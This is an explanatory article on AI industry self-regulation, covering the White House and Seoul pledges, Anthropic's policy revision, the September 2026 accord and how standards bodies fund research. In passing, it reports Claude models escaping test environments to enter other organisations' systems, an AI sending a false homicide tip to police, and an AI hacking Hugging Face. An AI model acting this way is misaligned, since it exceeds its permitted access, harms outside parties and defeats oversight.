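# Industry self-regulation of AI safety through standards bodies and binding commitments

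## What industry self-regulation is and how a private rule comes to bind

In industry self-regulation, an industry's own organisations write rules for how its companies behave and do at least some of the enforcement. The age ratings on American video games and many of the rules for stockbrokers come from such schemes. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 consumer-protection schemes, uses a looser definition. It covers any group of firms or professionals that agree to act "according to a set of rules or principles decided by themselves", so an agreement counts even if nobody enforces it.

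In artificial intelligence, the companies in question are the frontier developers, the few that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Definitions of the frontier vary. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of company promises, the pledges about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a threshold that changes as new models are released. The European Union's AI Act instead uses the amount of computation in training, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026). Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework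 and can change it.

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House safety accord that came with no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

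### Four kinds of organisation

A trade association promotes the common interests of its member companies, mostly through lobbying, publicity and shared projects. The frontier developers have one, the Frontier Model Forum. When the Forum launched in 2023, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Forum would use its members' expertise to produce technical evaluations, benchmarks, best practices and standards. A trade association can draft a rule, but its members fund the association and can leave it.

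A standards body writes technical requirements by an agreed procedure. Committees at the Society of Automotive Engineers, for example, write specifications for vehicles. Industry standards often contain more technical detail than national or international ones, according to *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025). The standards body usually cannot enforce its standards. Companies follow them because a customer, an insurer or a law requires it, or because their parts would otherwise not fit other companies' parts.

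A self-regulatory organisation has more power. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and can punish them, often under a government supervisor. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, works this way. According to Capital One's investor guide *What is FINRA?*, a brokerage must register with FINRA before it can trade for clients, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA.

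A professional body binds individuals. A bar association, for example, sets duties that lawyers keep when they change firms. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models treat rules, describes such bodies as narrow in scope, because they govern only professional conduct, but severe in their penalties, because a practitioner can lose the licence to work. American AI engineers need no licence to train a model, so no professional body can threaten them with this penalty.

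An organisation's name is a poor guide to what kind of organisation it is. A body that calls itself an authority but cannot fine, suspend or expel anyone is, for these purposes, a standards body.

### The chain from research to penalty

A safety rule comes to change what companies do through a series of steps. Researchers produce a finding, a body turns it into a written requirement, companies become obliged to meet it, someone inspects them, and those that fall short are penalized. Consider an invented AI rule under which, before its own staff put any new model to work, a developer must test whether the model can break into computer networks unaided.

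The research here consists of building the test, which means setting up practice networks with known weaknesses, a procedure for letting the model attack them and a way to score the attempts. Without this test, the rule requires companies to measure something that nobody can measure. A finding is a result that people outside the research team can rely on, for instance that a model that gets into six of ten practice networks can usually get into a small company's real one. If there is no such finding, developers can run the test and report a score, but nobody knows what score should stop them.

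The written requirement has to specify whether a model counts as new after another month of training, whether a trial by a handful of engineers counts as putting it into use, and how many attempts the model gets in a test. Ansari points out that repeated sampling and better surrounding software can draw out abilities that the bare model lacks on a single try. A developer free to choose the number of attempts could therefore test briefly and truthfully report a pass. If these details aren't written down, companies can all report that they comply but mean different things by it.

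So far nobody has to comply. A requirement is only advice until companies accept it or someone imposes it on them.

Inspection means that someone other than the developer reads the test logs and perhaps repeats a sample of the tests. In a formal inspection, called an audit, an outside party examines whether a company meets stated requirements. Without inspection, the public has only the company's word. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes AI companies' voluntary commitments as lacking external verification, with the companies themselves defining what safety means, judging whether they have met their own standards and interpreting the results.

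If an inspector finds that one developer skipped the network test and no penalty follows, the next developer with a deadline will probably skip it too. Self-regulatory bodies can fine a member, exclude it or publish the accusation. *Cooperator-driven and defector-driven punishments* (2019), a study of how punishment affects cooperation, treats at least the possibility of punishment as essential to any self-regulatory scheme. The OECD review likewise warns that members have little incentive to comply fully where monitoring and enforcement are weak.

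A rule can fail because the test it requires is worthless, however strict the inspection, or because no company has to run the test. Research, finding and wording determine whether obeying the rule would prevent any harm, and obligation, inspection and penalty determine whether companies obey it.

### How firmly a rule can bind

The obligation can be anything from a press release to an act of a legislature. At the weak end, the frontier developers might announce that they will run the network test. Companies did something close to this in 2023, when they promised in the White House document to conduct internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) covering biological and cyber risks. They meant the promise to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Such a pledge is a voluntary commitment, which no one outside the company can enforce unless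 a law or contract attaches to it. Breaking it can hurt the company's reputation, but only if outsiders find out, and they would not see that an internal test had been skipped.

A membership contract makes a company's promise an obligation to other companies. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) gives the example of trade associations that require their members to use the association's contract terms. If the developers' association put the network test into its membership terms, the commitment would be binding in that someone other than the company that made it could impose a penalty. The harshest workable penalty would be expulsion, because a company facing a heavy fine could resign first. Ansari adds that a self-regulatory body has no power over a company that never joined, or over a person who downloads an openly published model and alters it.

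A rule gains force when a company must accept it to get something it needs. Cloud platforms already impose rules as a condition of access. Google's cloud service, for example, runs its own filter for child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Anthropic's Claude, in addition to anything Anthropic does. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and judged ten to be primary levers for cloud platforms and marketplaces and one to be a primary lever for voluntary industry bodies. These are one researcher's judgements, and they leave out industry bodies that set up independent auditors or accredited laboratories. Such bodies might do better.

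This method cannot impose the network test on every developer. A cloud marketplace handles customers' requests, so it cannot enforce the test on a model that is still in internal use and has no customers. The owner of a data centre could make the test a condition of renting the computers, but this would not bind a developer that owns its data centres.

Governments can also let private bodies write rules and then make those rules compulsory. Legislators sometimes incorporate a standards body's text into law, and agencies can make private rules a condition of a permit or a government contract, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* explains. The OECD found that some governments require financial services businesses to join a self-regulatory scheme before they may operate, and can revoke their licences to support the scheme's enforcement. Self-regulation first entered US federal securities law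 more than 80 years ago, according to FINRA. In Europe, the AI Act relies on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into concrete obligations, and industry has a large part in shaping both, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). With legal backing, the network test could reach companies that would never have volunteered. A public authority could also step in when private enforcement fails.

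With a statute, the legislature writes the duty itself. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how the state implements it to matter well beyond California. The closest thing to the invented rule is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate the strongest of three current federal proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long time in this industry, and a private body could in principle move much faster.

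Some demands do not fit on this scale. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. A White House task force then declared that AI companies must report security incidents and remedy the harm, and called this "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, 2026). Congress had passed no frontier AI statute that penalized companies for refusing.

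### Why rivals want common rules, and why outsiders doubt them

One reason competitors might want rules, even though rules cost money, is that an accident at one company hurts the others. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that customers can observe the reputation of an industry or a firm more easily than the quality of a particular product, so careful and careless companies partly share a reputation. The careless company is a free rider because it benefits from that reputation without paying to earn it. Trout calls the event that AI developers should fear an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania that damaged the whole American nuclear industry.

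No AI accident on that scale had happened when Trout wrote, so the argument relied on analogy with other industries. Events in 2026 give the argument some support. The hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, led to a class action against OpenAI, but according to Duball, the safety push that the hack prompted also drew in OpenAI's competitors.

Competition also penalises a company that spends on safety when its rivals do not. Companies have a commercial reason to do some safety work, since a chatbot that doesn't invent facts is a better product. Trout argues that protection against rare catastrophes brings no such reliable advantage, so a company racing for customers will put it off. In the invented case, a developer that holds back a model for two weeks of network tests falls two weeks behind every rival that does not. A common rule removes this disadvantage by imposing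 the same delay on everyone. Trout's evidence that companies do too little is only suggestive. It includes press accounts of rushed or late safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures opinion and is weak evidence of what any company spends.

Another motive for self-regulation is to forestall legislation. In a number of the schemes the OECD reviewed, the industry had acted to avoid more direct government intervention. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* adds that governments often build on systems that began privately, so an industry that thinks regulation is inevitable has reason to organise first and shape the rules that follow.

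These motives lead to rules of different quality. A company that fears an accident at a rival needs a rule that prevents accidents. A company that wants equal costs can accept any rule that applies equally to everybody, even a weak one, and a company that wants to avoid legislation needs a rule that looks adequate to legislators.

This is why people commonly suspect that companies will write the rules to suit themselves, which they can do without outright dishonesty. The OECD warns that a scheme's founders may have to weaken its rules to win enough support, that the body may grow too close to the businesses it oversees, and that a few dominant members may run it in their own favour or use it to keep newcomers out. In the network test, for example, a developer whose next model will probably get into six practice networks has a reason to argue for a limit of eight. The largest developers might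 prefer a very demanding test if a start-up could not afford to run it.

Defenders of self-regulation reply that hardly anyone outside the companies knows enough to write the rules. They have a point. Governments are short of technical staff and money, and *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* says this shortage creates pressure to fall back on self-regulation, and that AI increases the pressure. But while this supports giving companies a large part in drafting the rules, it is a much weaker reason for letting them inspect and punish themselves.

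It is hard to tell from the OECD review how often the suspicion is right. Governments, businesses and civil society groups supplied the material for its 23 cases, mostly without independent evaluation, and the review does not cover areas where self-regulation has been ineffective.

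## What AI companies have pledged since 2023 and what they have kept

Since 2023, AI companies have made four main collective pledges, enough to test the suspicion that industries write rules to suit themselves. Outsiders have tried to check whether the companies kept the earlier ones. Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking any of the four.

| Pledge | Signatories | Main undertaking | Who checks | Penalty |
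|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | Nobody | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies | Publish a safety framework with limits on risk, and hold back models that exceed them | Each company checks itself | None |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external auditor and a board committee | An auditor that each company hires | None stated |
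| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ten principles for responsible development | No checker announced | None announced |

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration invited Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to Washington to announce eight promises. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies undertook to:

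- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- share information about managing risks with each other, governments and researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from thieves and disloyal staff;
- help outsiders find and report flaws;
- develop watermarks or similar tools that tell users when AI made something;
- report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and what people should use them for;
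- give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of these promises are almost impossible to break. Any company with a few researchers working on bias can say it prioritizes such research. Other promises had gaps, which Ee and O'Brien pointed out at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. The companies promised to test their models but not to act on the results in any particular way, so a company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still keep its word. The watermarking promise sounded as if it covered all AI output, but the detailed text covered only sound and images, which left out AI-written propaganda. The companies also disagreed about whether to publish model weights for anyone to download, as Meta had done with some of its best models. They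 settled on a promise to release weights only when they intended to.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any in the industry, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release one model after another without the promises applying to any of them. For the September group, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

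No one had the job of checking whether companies kept their commitments to the White House, but Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed all sixteen signatories from the outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The promise about social risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, takes steps on privacy and protects children. The team then searched what each company had published about itself up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. A company scored a point on an indicator only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

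The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

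A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so the scores do not show that companies broke half their promises. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish such evidence, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against spies. Some of the companies with a zero for weight security hardly develop models at all, so that promise did not fit them.

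The scores can also be too generous. A company could earn a point with its own account of what it did, which nobody checked. A company that had for years paid outsiders to find bugs would get the same credit as one that started because of the pledge. The Forum members' lead is also hard to interpret because they are large companies that publish a lot. The study therefore measures what companies disclose better than it measures what they do.

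Two years after the first companies signed, Wang and colleagues still found it highly uncertain what the companies had done to keep their pledges. They recommended that future pledges state what counts as success, suit the kind of company that signs, and require companies to report on their progress, for instance after six months.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Unlike the first White House group, they included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates.

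Each company agreed to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's severe risks intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below those thresholds. This filled one of the gaps in the 2023 commitments, which had attached no consequence to a bad test result.

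But each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them. Outsiders could easily check only whether a framework existed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories, and xAI's framework was still a draft.

### Anthropic rewrites its own promise

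Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it the company promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put the necessary safety measures in place in time.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy, which dropped this general promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic moved some of the stricter safeguards into the second group. It retained a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

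Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company stops while its competitors carry on, the less careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that its tests often did not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a state.

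Critics objected that a promise to stop matters only if the company keeps it when stopping hurts its business. Competitors were already racing in 2023, so the promise was supposed to withstand the pressure that Anthropic cited. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told Time that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that raises alarm.

Anthropic may well be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but the episode exposes a weakness in the Seoul commitments. A company can avoid breaking its promise to stay below its thresholds by moving them. Anthropic could change the rule on its own, whereas under a membership contract it would have had to persuade other companies, and under a statute, a legislature. It did at least make the change in public, so critics could object.

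Later in 2026, there were signs that the problem went beyond one company. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that an outside review had found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The review was probably the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, released the same week.

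*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that seven experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of the index. Anthropic ranked highest and led in five of six areas, but the experts criticised its military work. The index also recorded companies across the industry dropping bans on military use and reversing their red lines. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reported that the industry as a whole failed to deal with existential threats.

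Unlike the scores for the White House commitments, these grades reflect the experts' own views of good practice, so a company could keep every promise it had made and still get a poor grade. Anthropic's first place means only that it outscored eight others, which it could do despite having weakened its most important promise a few months earlier.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The next collective pledge followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models left a test environment, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents of their own (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

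Meta, one of the companies the accord would cover, produced the first draft. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had been talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner for China's president, according to Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support, as Stan reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Two sources said administration officials also helped shape the text. The account rests on anonymous sources, but two news organisations obtained it separately.

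On 29 September, President Trump signed the accord with the heads or founders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. Only those six companies signed, although Trump spoke of a large group of signatories and more than 30 people sat at the table. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges, sent Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos to the lunch but did not sign. The accord circulates as both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

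It runs to fewer than 400 words. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that prevent models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
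2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The third point is an advance on 2023 and 2024, when the companies had not agreed to any general outside check on whether they kept their promises. However, the auditor judges only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so an honest auditor could approve a weak filter that works as designed. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and none of the four points requires anyone to publish them. The text says the auditor must be independent but does not otherwise specify who may serve.

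In another respect, the accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments. The companies agreed on how to organise their safety work and promised to fix problems, but they set no level of risk at which they would hold back a model and left each company to decide its own limits.

The second point depends on executives listening to their own staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dismissed employees' security concerns months before its AI hacked Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had pushed for faster model testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. A board committee that hears directly from the internal team might have caught this if its members had been willing to overrule the executives.

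Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also spoke of appointing about ten people to oversee the effort. They note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. A commitment that is only morally binding is voluntary. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", but under the accord each company answers to its own board and to an auditor it hires, not to the other companies.

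In AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that failed to comply. He considered the audit the strongest tool in the document but doubted that it would stop incidents. He also thought that companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing. That seems right, but the pressure comes from the threat of a law, so it will last only as long as companies think a law is likely.

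### The deadlines

The accord contained no dates. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that demanded incident reports, began work in October (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

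Press accounts disagree about how binding the accord is. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, the news site that broke the story, which called the accord nonbinding. Without a penalty, "nonbinding" is the more accurate description.

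Dates are still useful because they make some failures easy to see. On 1 January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, and a company that refuses to answer will look bad. There was no equally simple way to check the promise to prioritise research on bias.

The companies have only modest obligations to meet by these dates, though. They have to hire auditors, but no date applies to the auditors' work. The roadmap due in December is a plan for controls that may come later, and the board meeting is only an aim. The auditors must also be hired a month before the minimum standards are due, so they may at first have little to check a company against. In early December neither deadline had passed, so the accord had no record of success or failure yet.

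### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, several developers signed a much more general British document. King Charles III had invited the companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had stayed out of the White House accord.

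The ten principles are supposed to protect the environment and ensure that AI serves people. According to LaCasse, developers pledge to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

An inspector could do little with wording like "honest by design," which might mean that a model never lies to a user, that it rarely does so in tests, or that its developer tried to train it to be honest. Companies with very different models could all sign in good faith. The principles may influence public debate, but someone would have to turn them into measurable requirements before anyone could tell whether a company had kept them.

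### The case for pledges

The most obvious advantage of voluntary pledges is speed. The September accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, and the companies had agreed on dates about two months later. Congress was at an impasse throughout, and Trump opposed federal legislation. According to Duball, Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates voluntary commitments as the weakest in design of six ways of governing AI, though this is one researcher's judgement. It includes them because they are what actually governs the most capable systems. Critics who dismiss the pledges need to explain what would have replaced them in those years.

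Pledges can also outlast the governments that ask for them. Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 commitments stayed in place after a later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. They may have survived partly because they demanded so little and were not enforced, which gave nobody much reason to cancel them.

Pledges also let companies try out different methods before a legislature fixes one of them, and use the same method in several countries. A company that isn't worried about fines may think more about safety and less about its legal exposure. The pledges gave companies and governments a common vocabulary. After Seoul, companies on three continents were writing about thresholds, mitigations and safety frameworks, and outsiders could compare what they wrote. Ee and O'Brien suggested that the White House's support may have eased companies' fear that competition law forbade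 them to cooperate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the 2023 announcement.

Pledges may also lead to laws. California's SB 53 requires the safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories had promised voluntarily, and the European Union's code of practice covers similar topics. The signatories of the September accord wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn their four steps into laws or regulations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

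A pledge can also delay a law. Ee and O'Brien wrote in 2023 that the commitments might help regulation along or block it. The events of September 2026 fit better with the commitments blocking regulation, at least in Washington. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to limit the development of AI and presented self-policing as the answer to public fears. Eight days earlier, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had called for mandatory testing and independent reviews of the most advanced models, and the United States had declined to join them. Congress had been deadlocked before the accord, so it is impossible to know whether it would otherwise have acted.

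Under the pledges, companies have published safety frameworks, shared some information and set up a joint organisation. There is much less evidence that a collective pledge ever made a company give up something it badly wanted, such as an early release. Companies do sometimes hold back by choice. Rugaber and colleagues reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. OpenAI made that decision itself, and none of the four pledges gives an outsider the power to order an unwilling company to halt a rollout.

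## How industry bodies pay for research on risk

Someone has to pay for the research behind the invented network test before anyone can write it into a rule. If one company paid for it alone, its rivals would benefit for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to go first. Companies in an industry often deal with this by paying into a common fund.

### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of funding is membership dues. They are predictable but usually small, because the body has to set them at a level its least enthusiastic member will pay.

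A levy scales each member's payment to its size. An association of AI developers that charged 0.1% of revenue would have collected about $13 million from OpenAI for 2025, based on press reports that put the company's revenue at about $13 billion. The same rate on the whole of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would have raised about $350 million for 2024, when Alphabet's revenue was $350 billion, most of it from advertising. Counting only AI revenue would cut Google's bill sharply, but accountants would then have to decide how much of the price of an advertisement beside an AI-written search answer counts as AI revenue.

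Members can also pay for single projects. Companies pay more willingly when they know what they will get, and those with no interest in a question need not contribute. The drawback is that a question no member wants answered gets no money.

Finally, members can lend staff, computing power or access to their models. In AI, access can matter more than cash, since an outside researcher with a $400,000 grant cannot buy time with a model that its developer keeps private. But a company can withdraw access more easily than it can take back a grant. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. Two of the three held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, NIST. All three want companies to commit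 money and access together for several years, so that companies cannot quietly withdraw either.

### Who controls the research

However the money arrives, the value of the research depends on who picks the questions, who may publish and who owns the results.

A sponsor that chooses the research questions can avoid awkward ones. For example, it might pay for a study of whether a model can break into a well-defended bank, but never for one on whether it can break into a poorly defended dentist's office. The public would then get the wrong impression of the risk, even though every study was honest.

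A sponsor with a veto over publication can let researchers study any question and then withhold the unfavorable results. The harm goes beyond the loss of those results, because readers who see only the reassuring ones will trust them too much.

After a study ends, the owner of a test can refuse to let an inspector use it, and can withhold the raw data from anyone who wants to check the result. Owners can also use joint research to hold back a competitor, which is a matter for competition law.

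### Buildings and fires

ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and air-conditioning engineers, pays for research and writes building standards. Its members are individuals, although many work for equipment makers. Its research money comes from its own income and from donations by members and companies. Volunteer committees, whose members know which parts of a standard rest on weak evidence, propose research questions. Outside researchers, often at universities, then compete for the contracts.

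In the 1990s ASHRAE paid Richard de Dear and Gail Brager to find out whether office workers feel comfortable at the temperatures that laboratory experiments recommend. They assembled about 21,000 sets of measurements from 160 buildings. The laboratory model worked well in air-conditioned buildings, but people who could open the windows were comfortable over a wider range of temperatures and accepted warmer rooms in warm weather. ASHRAE's 2004 comfort standard added a method that lets designers use less cooling in such buildings. ASHRAE had therefore paid for evidence in favour of less air conditioning, even though its members and donors included air-conditioner makers. This is one study, and others may have gone differently. Engineers who commission a study may also later help write the standard that relies on it, which is a weakness of the arrangement.

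The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes fire codes used across the United States, keeps its research more separate from its rule-writing. The Fire Protection Research Foundation manages the studies and has its own officers and nine trustees, according to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *The Fire Protection Research Foundation welcomes new trustee*. The engineering society ASPE notes that the Foundation's research panels are separate from the NFPA committees that write the codes. NFPA Journal's *Research Driven* (2022) reports that the NFPA gave the Foundation a $6 million endowment in 2008, which covers part of its running costs. The rest comes from sources such as management fees on industry projects, grant work and conference fees.

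Property insurers formed the Foundation's first paid research group. They began in 2009 by testing the large, slow ceiling fans that were becoming common in warehouses, because they worried the moving air would interfere with sprinklers. The tests led to new requirements in the NFPA's sprinkler standard, and the group has since completed more than 30 projects.

Other work concerned smoke alarms. Modern furniture contains foams and synthetics that burn fast, so a room can now reach flashover, the point at which nearly everything in it ignites, in under four minutes, compared with more than 20 in the past. A federal study in 2004 found that alarms still worked but left people less time to escape than in the 1970s. The Foundation and its partners measured the smoke from current household products, and according to NFPA Journal (2022), this work led to new tests in two American alarm standards.

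The Fire Protection Research Foundation's *Research Foundation Policies for the Conduct of Research Projects* (2014) gives sponsors much more power at the start of a project than at the end. Sponsors set the scope. A panel of at least three people, including independent experts, then advises on contractors and reviews the work. Sponsors may sit on the panel but cannot vote. The Foundation keeps the copyright and publishes the final report unless the work broke the contract or the Foundation's policies. Anyone unhappy with a decision to withhold a report can appeal to the trustees.

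A sponsor can therefore leave a question out but cannot easily suppress an answer. Property insurers want to learn about hazards early because they pay when a warehouse burns down. If they wanted reassurance instead, their ability to leave questions out would be a serious flaw. An AI developer that pays for a test, by contrast, may have to delay its own model if the model fails. Insurers that cover AI accidents would have motives more like those of property insurers, so they might be better sponsors.

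### The Health Effects Institute

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study how exhaust affects people's health. Because the agency regulated the companies, neither side had much reason to trust research the other had paid for, so they agreed to split the cost.

The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) describes how the Institute limits its sponsors' influence. Sponsors approve board members, but nobody affiliated with a sponsor can serve on the board or the scientific committees. Sponsors may suggest research questions, but a research committee makes the final choice. When a study ends, a separate review committee writes a critique of it, which the Institute publishes with the report. The Institute takes no positions on policy, and it releases all results and the underlying data,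 except where this would expose participants' private information.

Its best-known test came in the late 1990s. The Six Cities study, published by Harvard researchers in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study for the American Cancer Society found a 17% difference for fine particles. The EPA relied on both studies to set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

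Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent check, and the American Cancer Society later did the same. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), published by the Institute, describes the precautions in detail. The Institute's board appointed a panel of nine experts and excluded anyone who had worked on the studies. Thirteen research teams applied. The panel checked applicants for ties to the original researchers and for signs of campaigning for or against the new limits, and chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Under a written agreement, the original researchers kept their data and the Canadians owned their new analyses. The original researchers could answer questions and publish comments but took no part in the reanalysis.

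Auditors first compared a sample of the data with the original records and found a few errors, none of which materially changed the results. The Canadians then repeated the calculations. For the Six Cities study, they got a relative risk of 1.28 (a death rate 28% higher in the most polluted city), compared with 1.26 originally. For the Cancer Society study, they got 1.18, compared with 1.17.

The team also tested other explanations, with mixed results. Adding marital status or lung function made no real difference. But the effect of fine particles looked stronger among people who had not finished high school, and it shrank, without disappearing, when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide. Although the critics had been wrong about the main result, these findings supported their view that there was more to learn.

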